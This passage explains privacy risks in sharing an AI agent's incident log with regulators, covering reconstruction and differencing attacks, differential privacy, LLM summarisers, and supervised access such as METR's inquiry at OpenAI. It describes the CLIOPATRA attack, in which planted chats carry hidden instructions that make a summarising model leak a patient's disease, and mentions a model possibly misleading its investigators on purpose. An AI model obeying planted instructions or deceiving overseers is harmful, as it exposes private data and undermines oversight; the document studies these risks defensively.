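If the error E grows more slowly than √n, written E = o(√n), a questioner who asks enough questions can rebuild all but a small fraction of the database. The calculation is practical even for large databases.

The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose a guess at the database is wrong about 100 of the 412 people, with 50 false "yes" values and 50 false "no" values. If the questioner picks about half of the people at random, some of these mistakes cancel out, and the guess typically gives a count about 5 away from the true one (√100 / 2). An answer accurate to within one or two would usually rule the guess out. To prevent this, the answers need errors about as large as these differences, which grow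 with the square root of the number of people.

For 412 people, the square root is about 20, but this isn't an exact threshold because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) simulated the attack on data from 100 people, where the square root is 10. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 4, the attack recovered 95% of the values after 1,150 questions and 99% after 2,050. With 2,550 questions, it stayed above 95% until the standard deviation reached 7.

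They also attacked Diffix, a commercial product made by the company Aircloak. Diffix sat between analysts and a database, added noise to every count and allowed unlimited queries. Aircloak advertised that France's data protection authority had evaluated the product against the GDPR's criteria for anonymity. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

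Cohen and Nissim knew the client numbers in a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C". They chose a range of client numbers containing 73 loans and asked 3,500 questions, each about how many "C" loans were in a different, nearly random part of that range. Diffix added more noise to its answers when a question had more conditions, so listing clients one by one would have made the answers too noisy to use. Instead, they put each client number through a formula and selected clients by one digit of the result, which took one condition.

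The noise had a standard deviation of 4, so roughly a third of the answers were off by more than 4. Software then searched for the loan statuses that fitted all 3,500 answers with the smallest total error. It got all 73 right, and did equally well on three larger ranges of up to 142 loans.

Aircloak responded to the attack by restricting the functions that analysts could use, according to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), which presents a different attack on Diffix. A later version, *Diffix Elm* (2022), doesn't let analysts choose which people a count includes. This is a stronger defense than restricting functions, because the attack Aircloak was responding to depends on asking about thousands of different sets of people.

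An official with access to a query system could run 3,500 questions from a script, but would not send that many by letter. To withstand unlimited questions, the clinic group might need to add errors of around 20 to its counts, which could turn a count of 35 into anything from 15 to 55. It could add much less noise if it limited the number of questions, and differential privacy offers a way to calculate how much noise it would need.

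### When a refusal is an answer

The group could also give exact answers but check each new question against its earlier answers, and refuse if the combination would reveal something about one person. Computer scientists call this query auditing. It is harder than it sounds, because harmless answers can combine in unexpected ways. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three equations that fit the clinic like this:

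- The agent changed the record of exactly one of Ali, Bea and Cy.
- It changed the record of exactly one of Bea and Di.
- It changed the record of exactly one of Ali and Di.

If the agent had changed Ali's record, it would have left Di's alone and therefore changed Bea's. That would make at least two changes among Ali, Bea and Cy, which contradicts the first answer. So the three answers, each "one", show that the agent changed Di's and Cy's records and left Ali's and Bea's alone.

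Even an auditor who catches all such combinations can leak information by refusing to answer. Suppose three patients had appointments with the same doctor between 9.00 and 9.30, and the regulator asks how many of those bookings the agent changed. An answer of one or two wouldn't show whose bookings were changed, but zero or three would reveal this for every patient. If the auditor refuses only when the answer is zero or three, the regulator can infer from a refusal that the agent changed either none of the bookings or all of them. If one of the patients has already complained that the agent cancelled their appointment, the regulator can tell that it changed all three.

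Shmatikov credits a similar example to Nissim. Someone learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses because the largest is 5, and answering would reveal that all three numbers are 5. The refusal reveals the same thing, since there is no other possible reason for it.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a question without looking at the true answer, using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the questioner already has. It can, for example, check every answer that is still possible and refuse if any would reveal a person's data. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new. For the three appointments, the group would always refuse, even if the true answer was one.

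The drawback is that the auditor refuses many questions whose true answers would have been safe. For yes-or-no data, a strict version would refuse every count, even how many of the 412 people had a changed record, because the answer might turn out to be everybody. A usable version has to disregard very unlikely answers, so somebody must estimate how likely each answer is without using the log.

Simulatable auditing works better for sums of quantities that can take any value, such as how many days earlier or later each patient's appointment moved. Each answer gives one equation in 412 unknowns. Since 412 independent equations would determine every value, the group can answer at most 411 independent questions before it has to refuse all new ones. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that refusals of such sums are rare when the database is large. *Statistical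 Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different kind of auditor, which tracks what its refusals have revealed.

When an incident affects a few dozen people, agreeing on a short list of tables seems simpler than running an auditor. An official who needs an answer that isn't in those tables could ask to see the relevant entries under supervision.

### What changes between two reports

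Reporting laws require the group to report the same incident several times, which creates differences between reports even if nobody asks a follow-up question. The first notice is the least risky because "about 35" and "about 410" are too imprecise to subtract reliably. Later reports have exact totals and more breakdowns.

Suppose the group's update leaves out Helen Price because staff overlooked her entry, and the final report corrects this:

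| | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| People with a changed record | 34 | 35 |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 8 | 9 |
| At the sexual health clinic | 2 | 3 |
| Lost an urgent appointment | 10 | 11 |

Neither report combines age, clinic and urgency. But if the group made only this one correction, comparing the two reports shows that the additional person is in their thirties, attends the sexual health clinic and lost an urgent appointment. If Helen Price mentioned at work that a clinic phoned her weeks after everyone else, her colleagues can work out which clinic it was.

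Several corrections at once make this harder. If staff added six people and removed five, the total would also rise by one, but the other differences would not describe any single person. A reader usually can't tell which happened unless the group explains the correction, which a regulator would normally want.

Rounding gives uneven protection. If the group rounds every number to the nearest five, three rows of the table look the same in both reports, but the sexual health clinic's row changes from 0 to 5 because 2 rounds down and 3 rounds up. The reader no longer learns the person's age but can still link the person to the clinic, which is the most sensitive fact.

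When a correction affects a few people, it would be safer to update only the overall total and wait to revise the breakdowns until there are enough corrections, perhaps ten, to hide each one. The group could give the regulator the exact breakdowns separately, marked as not for publication. Withdrawing the earlier report wouldn't help, because somebody may have kept a copy.

A later report can also expose people by adding breakdowns, even if none of the earlier numbers change. The census researchers first ran their attack with 32 sets of tables and could rebuild the records of 82.9 million people with certainty. Adding two more sets, both about race, let them do this for another 14.3 million. The group should check each new table together with all the earlier ones.

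None of these attacks used reports about an AI agent. A typical incident report has perhaps a few dozen totals, compared with billions in the census tables, so probably no one could rebuild the whole clinic log from reports alone. Differencing is the more realistic risk because it can require just two numbers.

### Two regulators with one answer each

The two numbers may also go to different agencies. Suppose the data protection authority asks how many people's records the agent changed, and the group answers 35. A health inspectorate investigating the suspected fault with birth years asks for the total without patients born before 1930, and gets 34. Neither answer identifies anyone on its own. If the agencies share their figures with each other or both publish them, the two numbers together identify Edith Moss.

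An auditor that keeps a separate history for each regulator would approve both answers. The group should instead keep one history for all recipients, because agencies such as California's Office of Emergency Services may share the reports they receive. That history should also include anything the group has told patients or journalists.

Simulatable auditing is safe because the questioner knows everything that the decision to answer or refuse depends on. A shared history breaks this condition, because the inspectorate doesn't know what the data protection authority asked or learned. If the group refuses the inspectorate's question because of an earlier answer to the authority, the refusal may reveal something about that answer. It may also reveal that another agency is investigating, which the authority may have wanted to keep secret.

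The regulators could avoid this by appointing one of them to collect everyone's questions and share the answers. If they can't agree on that, the group can send the same tables to both, so that combining them reveals nothing new.

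## Adding noise to counts

The totals of 35 and 34 exposed Edith Moss because both were exact. If the clinic group had added a small random number to each, the answers might have been 33 and 36, and the regulator couldn't have told whether the agent changed the record of anyone born before 1930. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn from one person's data through such answers, whatever they ask or already know.

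### The guarantee

```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D') is in S]
```

D is the access record, and D' is the same record with one person's data added or removed. M is the procedure that turns the record into a randomised answer, and S is any set of possible answers, such as "34 or fewer". Pr is the probability over M's random draws, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. The inequality must hold for every such pair of records and every S.

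With ε at 0.1, including Edith Moss in the log can make any answer at most 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 with ε at 1 and 148 with ε at 5. Somebody who knows the rest of the log and starts out 50% sure that she is in it can be at most 52% sure after one answer with ε at 0.1, 73% with ε at 1, and 99% with ε at 5.

The guarantee covers only what people can learn because her own data was included. If the group announces that the fault cancelled every memory clinic booking that week, anyone who knows she had a booking learns that it was cancelled, and adding noise to the totals can't prevent that.

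### The Laplace mechanism

The usual way to meet the guarantee for a count takes five steps:

1. Decide what to protect, here everything the log holds about one person.
2. Find the sensitivity, the most that one person can change the count. For a count of people it is 1.
3. Divide the sensitivity by ε to get the scale, b.
4. Draw a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is e^(-|x|/b) / 2b. It peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides.
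5. Add the number to the true count and publish the result.

If the true count is 35 with Edith Moss and 34 without her, the two curves of possible noisy answers are one unit apart. At any point, one curve is at most e^(1/b) times as high as the other, which equals e^ε because b is 1/ε. The group can round the noisy answer or replace a negative one with zero, because changing the answer adds no privacy loss as long as the group doesn't go back to the log.

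The probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(-t/b). This falls to 5% when t is about 3b, so a count of people at ε = 1 is within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time. The table gives each count its own ε of 1 and assumes that one patient can have up to 20 records.

| Count | True value | Sensitivity | Published value, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose records the agent read | 412 | 1 | 409 to 415 |
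| People with a changed record | 35 | 1 | 32 to 38 |
| People with a changed record at the sexual health clinic | 3 | 1 | 0 to 6 |
| Records read | 480 | 20 | 420 to 540 |
| Records changed | 37 | 20 | 0 to 97 |

Noise of this size barely affects a count of 412 people but makes a count of three useless. Counting records instead of people makes the noise 20 times as large, even if nobody in this log has more than a few records. The group can't base the sensitivity on the patient with the most records in the log, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about that patient.

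Another option is to cap each person's contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) scales down the contribution of anyone who exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of two records, the noise would usually stay within 6, but a patient with five records would count as two, so the total would be too low. Counting people instead of records is generally simpler.

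### How privacy loss adds up

If the regulator could ask for the same total 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average would usually be within 0.3 of the true total. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the losses. Two answers with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, so 100 answers at ε = 1 could have a combined loss of 100. The privacy budget is the total loss allowed over all answers from one access record.

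Suppose 50 questions share a privacy budget of 1 equally. Each gets 0.02, so the noise scale is 50 and each answer is uncertain by about 150, which is too much for a count of 35 to be useful. If only five questions share the budget, each answer is uncertain by about 15.

Counts over separate groups of people together use only as much of the privacy budget as one count, a rule applied in *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A table of changed records by age band therefore uses ε once, since each person is in only one band. A table by clinic may use more, because some patients attend two.

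The group can also accept a weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. δ is roughly the chance that the protection fails. With δ at one in a million, the standard formula for normally distributed noise reduces the uncertainty for 50 questions from 150 to about 70, which is still far too much for the clinic.

### Who sets the budget

An ε of 1 means little to a patient or an official. Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas (2022), in *Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining*, start from something easier to discuss, the most that a release may raise an attacker's chance of guessing a fact about one person. For a maximum rise of g, their worst-case formula simplifies to

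```
ε = 2 × ln((1 + g) / (1 - g))
```

Limiting the rise to 30 percentage points, in the worst case from 35% to 65%, gives an ε of 1.24. Lowering the limit to 10 points gives an ε of 0.40, which makes a single count uncertain by about 7.5.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a value for ε. A smaller ε adds more noise, which makes it harder to see how bad the incident was, so the clinic group has a reason to choose a small value and an investigator has a reason to choose a large one. Because the data protection authority has to consider both the investigation and the patients, it seems best placed to decide, preferably before anyone asks a question.

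All recipients have to share one privacy budget for the access record. If two regulators each have a budget of 1 and compare their answers, the patients' total privacy loss can reach 2. Sending both regulators the same noisy answer causes no more privacy loss than sending it to one.

Once the budget runs out, the group has to refuse every new question about the log. These refusals reveal nothing about patients if they depend only on which questions came before, unlike refusals by an auditor that looks at the true answer first. But the budget may run out just as investigators learn what to ask. Corrections also use up the budget, such as when the group adds Helen Price's overlooked entry and publishes a new total with fresh noise.

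The authority could raise the privacy budget, but this would weaken the privacy already promised to every patient in the log. It seems better to reserve perhaps half of the budget for the final report. If the budget runs out, a regulator with the power to see exact figures can still receive counts without noise, so running out matters most for published figures and for recipients without that power.

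### Releasing a whole log

Sometimes a recipient wants the agent's sequence of actions, not only totals. Search engines faced a similar problem with their logs, which, like an agent's, consist largely of queries. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 users, replacing their user IDs with random numbers, and *The New York Times* identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. *Publishing Search Logs* (Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2012) recounts this case and considers stronger protections.

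One option is to make each user's searches look the same as those of several other users. An attacker can defeat this by opening several accounts and entering the same fake searches from each, so the target is hidden only among the attacker's own accounts.

Differential privacy without δ resists this attack, but Götz and colleagues proved that it can't produce a useful search log. A procedure that reliably publishes common searches must also have some chance of publishing any rare one, and there are so many possible rare searches that they would outnumber the common ones in the published log. Their own method, ZEALOUS, accepts a small δ and publishes only searches that enough people made. For improving a search engine, its results were about as useful as those of the weaker protections. They would be less useful after an incident, because the query that matters is often rare.

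Elkoumy and colleagues built a program, Amun, that keeps the sequences. It takes a log in which each case is one person's series of steps, such as a patient's route through a hospital. Amun removes cases that an attacker could already guess too easily, then duplicates or deletes other whole cases according to Laplace noise. It also shifts the times and assigns new case numbers. It never creates a sequence of steps that the original log didn't contain.

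They tested Amun on 14 public logs, three of which are medical. The sequence error measures how much the frequencies of consecutive steps have to shift to match the original. The time error does the same for the total time between steps, in months. These results allow an attacker's chance of guessing to rise by 20 percentage points:

| Log | Average ε | Sequence error, Amun | Sequence error, SaCoFa (an earlier method) | Time error, Amun |
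|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 1.31 | 32.2 | 121.3 | 4.4 months |
| Urinary tract infections | 2.87 | 5.5 | 25.6 | 39.3 months |
| Hospital | 0.21 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 11.3 months |

Amun did best on orderly logs, such as the infection log, which has 1,650 cases but only 50 different sequences. A case in that log usually resembles others, which makes it harder to single out. Removing easily guessed cases could increase the error. When Elkoumy and colleagues allowed a rise of 40 points, this step cut 580 different sequences from the sepsis log and raised the error from 43.4 to 101.6.

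The paper on Amun argues that removing cases doesn't affect privacy because the removal doesn't depend on private data. That is doubtful, since Amun uses the values in the log to estimate what an attacker could guess. The paper also assumes that one person's steps don't depend on another's, which is wrong for a booking agent that moves one patient into a slot it has taken from someone else.

A log released with Amun is poor evidence because some cancellations in it would be copies, some real ones would be missing, and no time could be matched with the database's own log. Amun may still help a hospital find bottlenecks.

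### Summaries written by language models

An operator with millions of sessions can't read them all, so it may have a language model summarise them. Anthropic does this for conversations with its model Claude, using a system called Clio. A model describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar descriptions and drops small groups. A larger model then summarises each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for private information. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) reports that these layers together reduced private information to undetectable levels in tests, and that differential privacy was difficult to apply to such rich text.

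In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn that person's disease. The attacker plants 49 chats that mention these details and contain hidden instructions to include the medical history in the summary. If the system publishes only groups of at least 50 chats, it publishes the planted chats' group only when the target's chat joins them.

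When Claude models ran the system, a simple version of the attack identified the correct disease for 34 of 100 invented patients, compared with 22 for guessing without the summaries. A more cautious version answered for only 17 patients, all correctly. Across four families of models, the privacy checker passed all 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations through such summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't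 know the question or the dates in advance, and the chats would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could know the question and dates.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service of its size. In the tests with Claude models, the cautious attack succeeded on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats but 2% among 100,000, even when the attacker knew five symptoms. But an incident log of 1,200 actions is close to the size at which the attack succeeded more often, and nobody would want to sample it. Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's log by sending emails that the agent reads, and an attacker who causes the incident knows when to send them.

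Liu and colleagues designed Urania to provide the missing privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, and each conversation contributes at most five keywords from a fixed list. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model writes the summaries from only the most frequent keywords. Because the model receives no conversation text, hidden instructions in a chat can't reach it.

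The summaries leave out more topics as the privacy protection gets stronger. With a total ε of about 17, they covered 72% of the topics that a version without privacy protection found. At about 5, they covered 8%. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε set to 25, and 15% to 51% of the diseases they extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Even an ε of 25 is a very weak guarantee, since it allows one person's data to make an answer up to 72 billion times as likely.

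A much smaller ε is practical with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), with a total ε of at most 0.04. The noise still ruled out precise comparisons of how complex people's requests were. Random sampling helps protect privacy because outsiders can't be sure a given conversation was included. Without sampling, a single count at ε = 0.04 would be uncertain by about 75, which is negligible in 2.1 million but more than twice the 35 patients with changed records.

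Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so someone with ten conversations could have up to ten times the privacy loss. Razeghi's method, DP-SPIN, can protect everything a person contributed. It sorts records into categories fixed in advance, adds noise to the totals, and lets a language model describe only those noisy totals. A separate program rejects any statement the totals don't support. Razeghi lists incident reports among the possible inputs but tested the method on consumer complaints and reviews. Fixed categories would let a regulator compare operators but wouldn't reveal kinds of faults that aren't on the list.

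Summaries can also mislead without exposing anyone. Anthropic warns that its system will find a problem in every conversation, however minor, if researchers ask it to. Since nobody reads the conversations, such errors are hard to catch. A regulator that asks what went wrong in each agent session should allow "nothing" as an answer.

### Approximate numbers and named victims

Article 33 of the GDPR calls for approximate numbers of people and records, so a noisy count of people fits. The clinic group could report "about 33 people, probably within 3", which states the uncertainty more precisely than most first notices do. Noise works less well near a legal threshold. A noisy count of 412 is safely below HIPAA's 500-person threshold, but with a noisy count of 499, the true count could be on either side.

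The group can't use noisy counts to identify which patients to notify, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any particular person is in the data. It has to take the names from the exact log. The regulator can't reliably use noisy totals to check that everyone got a letter, either. If the agent changed 35 people's records and the group wrote to 34 of them, the noisy totals might be 33 and 36. The regulator couldn't tell from those totals that the group forgot to write to Edith Moss, because the noise that protects her privacy also hides a difference of one person.

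Noise is therefore best suited to figures that the group or the regulator publishes, while the regulator works from exact ones.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A recipient that sees only noisy figures also has to trust whoever added the noise. The group could report 32 changed patients instead of 35 and blame chance, or keep drawing random numbers until it gets a low one. More noise makes either trick harder to detect. With 50 questions sharing a budget of 1, correctly drawn noise would turn a true count of 35 into zero or less about a quarter of the time.

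Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, let the group prove that it added the noise properly without revealing it. They build the noise from many coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. They also use commitments that anyone can add together without opening them. For the clinic, it would work like this:

1. The group commits to a 1 for each person with a changed record and a 0 for everyone else.
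2. It secretly chooses a 0 or 1 for each coin, commits to the choices, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1.
3. The group and the regulator then generate a public random bit for each coin, using a method that neither can control alone.
4. Wherever the public bit is 1, the group flips its secret coin.
5. The group publishes the number of people plus the total of the coins. The regulator combines the commitments and checks that they match this sum, then subtracts half the number of coins, the expected total.

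The group can't bias the coins because it commits to them before it sees the public bits, and the regulator can't work out the noise because it never sees the secret coins. Both protections assume limits on computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that no system can protect against both a group and a regulator that have unlimited computing power.

Coin flips are an inefficient source of noise for so few patients. By the paper's formula, an ε of 1 with δ at one in a million requires about 1,450 coins, which leaves the count uncertain by about 37 instead of 3. The formula is cautious, so fewer coins would probably be enough. *VDDP* (2025) instead proves the correctness of discrete Laplace noise, a whole-number version of the noise in the table above. Its proofs were 50 to about 4 million times faster to produce than those of a method based on coin flips.

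Neither method proves that the committed values match the source records, so the group could still commit to a 0 for three patients whose records the agent changed. A regulator that can obtain the exact count in confidence can spot a large understatement without a proof by checking whether the published figure is plausible. That check would not catch a group that had subtracted two or three patients from the count, because correctly generated noise is often that large.

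## Supervised inspection and what happens to disclosed material

A regulator can avoid much of the cryptography and noise by reading the full log where it is stored and taking away as little as possible. An inspector could sit in a locked room at the clinic group's offices, at a computer with no internet connection, and read all 1,200 entries, including patients' names. The inspector leaves phones and memory sticks outside and may not copy entries. Software records every search, so someone can later check whether the inspector looked up a neighbour. Before any notes leave the room, a second person checks them for details that could identify a patient.

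The regulator would do better to keep the record of searches itself and to have the notes checked by one of its own staff who isn't working on the case. If the group keeps the record, it can see what the inspector suspects. For example, if it sees a search for emails to patients, it can prepare an explanation. If the group's lawyers check the notes, they can remove embarrassing findings along with the names.

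A ban on copying also leaves the inspector with weak evidence if the group later disputes what the log contained. The inspector can solve this by writing down the root of the log's hash tree before starting, and then the entry number of each important event. The regulator can later demand those few entries and check them against the root.

### A working model from health research

Researchers in England have worked under similar conditions since 2020. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford and its partners built for the National Health Service, covers the family doctors' records of most people in England. It works like this:

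1. A researcher writes the analysis as a program and tests it on made-up records with the same columns as the real ones.
2. The system runs the program on the real, coded records, inside the data centres that already hold them, and adds the run to a public list.
3. The researcher removes counts of seven or fewer from the results and rounds the rest.
4. Two trained checkers read the results before releasing them.

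The researcher never handles a patient's row, which is also the model's main weakness when investigating an incident. Someone studying millions of patients can tolerate a few odd records, but an inspector has to see event 0417 to work out why the agent cancelled that booking. Human checkers also have limited time and can miss a differencing attack if they look at each release separately. The model would suit a regulator comparing many clinics that use the same agent, while a reading room suits the investigation of one night's log.

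Systems that restrict queries can also fail because somebody puts the wrong data behind them. METR (2026) describes how this happened to its own public viewer for agent transcripts in May 2026. The viewer let outsiders run queries that were supposed to reach only public data, but a bug made unpublished data reachable too. The database also held some output from sensitive models by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything non-public. A regulator might ask an organisation like METR to examine a log.

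### METR's access to OpenAI's logs

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is an unusually well documented case of supervised access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out its terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

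| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or OpenAI's own investigation. |
| Material | About 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' written reasoning, 1.2 million entries from a store of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers |
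| Access | On OpenAI's premises and by request. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or query the main model involved. |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. |

OpenAI withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained the main model, citing intellectual property. The investigators had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the text.

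The first transcripts the investigators received left out most of the activity in the incident. OpenAI provided about 80 and then, on request, about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message store. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

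A regulator could test the clinic group the same way, by drawing 100 changes from the booking database's log and looking for each one in the agent's log. At OpenAI, the company supplied both sets of records, so the test could expose a poor selection but not an operator that had falsified both.

Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the message store before OpenAI copied it, but couldn't rule this out. They also couldn't rule out successful tampering with the transcripts, or a small contribution from models other than the two they identified. The transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on one of those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A regulator will often have as much text to analyse, and should at least use a model that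 took no part in the incident.

OpenAI was under no obligation to let the investigators in, and this affected the report. They wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, with a law to compel it after serious incidents if companies won't agree. METR itself had asked for less. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or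 at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

A court can compel much wider access than OpenAI gave METR. The New York Times, other publishers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They wanted to see how ChatGPT had used their work, which meant reading the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case. The logs record chats rather than agents' actions, but the privacy problem is much the same.

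OpenAI keeps old conversations in a compressed form that it can't search directly, so it and the publishers agreed to decompress a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list that showed little more than dates. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample, while OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant part.

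In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but left private content, such as details of someone's finances or immigration status. The company proposed searching the sample of 20 million conversations for the publishers' names and for matching runs of words. For the rest, the parties could use labels from automatic classifiers instead of the text. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the Times keep its staff's chats private, while ChatGPT's users had no chance to object.

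Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the court considered even conversations without the publishers' text relevant, because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but found that three safeguards protected them: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike the wiretap targets in an earlier case.

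Stein was reviewing another judge's decision, so he had to decide only whether it was clearly wrong. He found it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* notes that outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's narrower proposal would have been enough, because the publishers' reply was under seal.

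The safeguards are weaker than they seem for a person whose conversation is in the sample. The sample's limited size lowers the chance of being included, but doesn't protect anyone who is. If de-identification missed a name in only one conversation in 10,000, the sample would still contain 2,000 conversations with a name. These people's privacy depends mostly on the protective order, which works only if every lawyer and expert obeys it. Stein's point about voluntary submission would not apply well to an agent's log, because Helen Price gave her details to a clinic and may not have known that it used an agent.

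Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang said that OpenAI had redacted too much. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, report that she ordered the company to redo the work quickly and remove less. The publishers complained that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and journalists, and that hashed conversation numbers made the logs harder to analyse, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces sanctions fight over ChatGPT logs*. Journalists' names are personal data, but the publishers needed to search the logs for them.

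Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers soon also asked for chats that OpenAI had deleted. On 9 March, Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these predated OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The parties were to negotiate the privacy safeguards afterwards, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. In about two months, the orders had grown from covering 20 million conversations to 108 million, although Stein had counted the sample's small size as a safeguard.

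In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A company spokesperson called the allegations false and accused the New York Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August OpenAI opposed penalties that could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

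OpenAI had by then used the sample itself. In October it told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The figure supports OpenAI's case only because the expert could search all the conversations, including the irrelevant ones. But an independent expert could have searched the sample for both sides, so the publishers' lawyers didn't necessarily need to read the conversations.

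Stein has not yet decided whether training on the publishers' work was fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations in November.

### Where disclosed material can go

A regulator that receives part of a log can link it with records it already has. If Helen Price has complained about her lost appointment, the regulator can match her complaint to the coded entry and may be better able to help her. Linking is more dangerous when an agency uses records for a purpose they weren't made for. In the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian agency now called Services Australia compared welfare records with annual incomes from the tax office. It spread each annual figure evenly over the year, and so wrongly demanded money from many people whose earnings had varied. A royal commission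 condemned the scheme in 2023. A benefits office could make a similar mistake with a clinic log if it took "cancelled" to mean that the patient had not wanted the appointment.

Agencies can also pass data to each other. In August 2025 the US tax authority gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and in November a federal judge found that this had broken the law protecting tax records. The law gave those taxpayers grounds for a complaint but did not stop ICE from getting their addresses.

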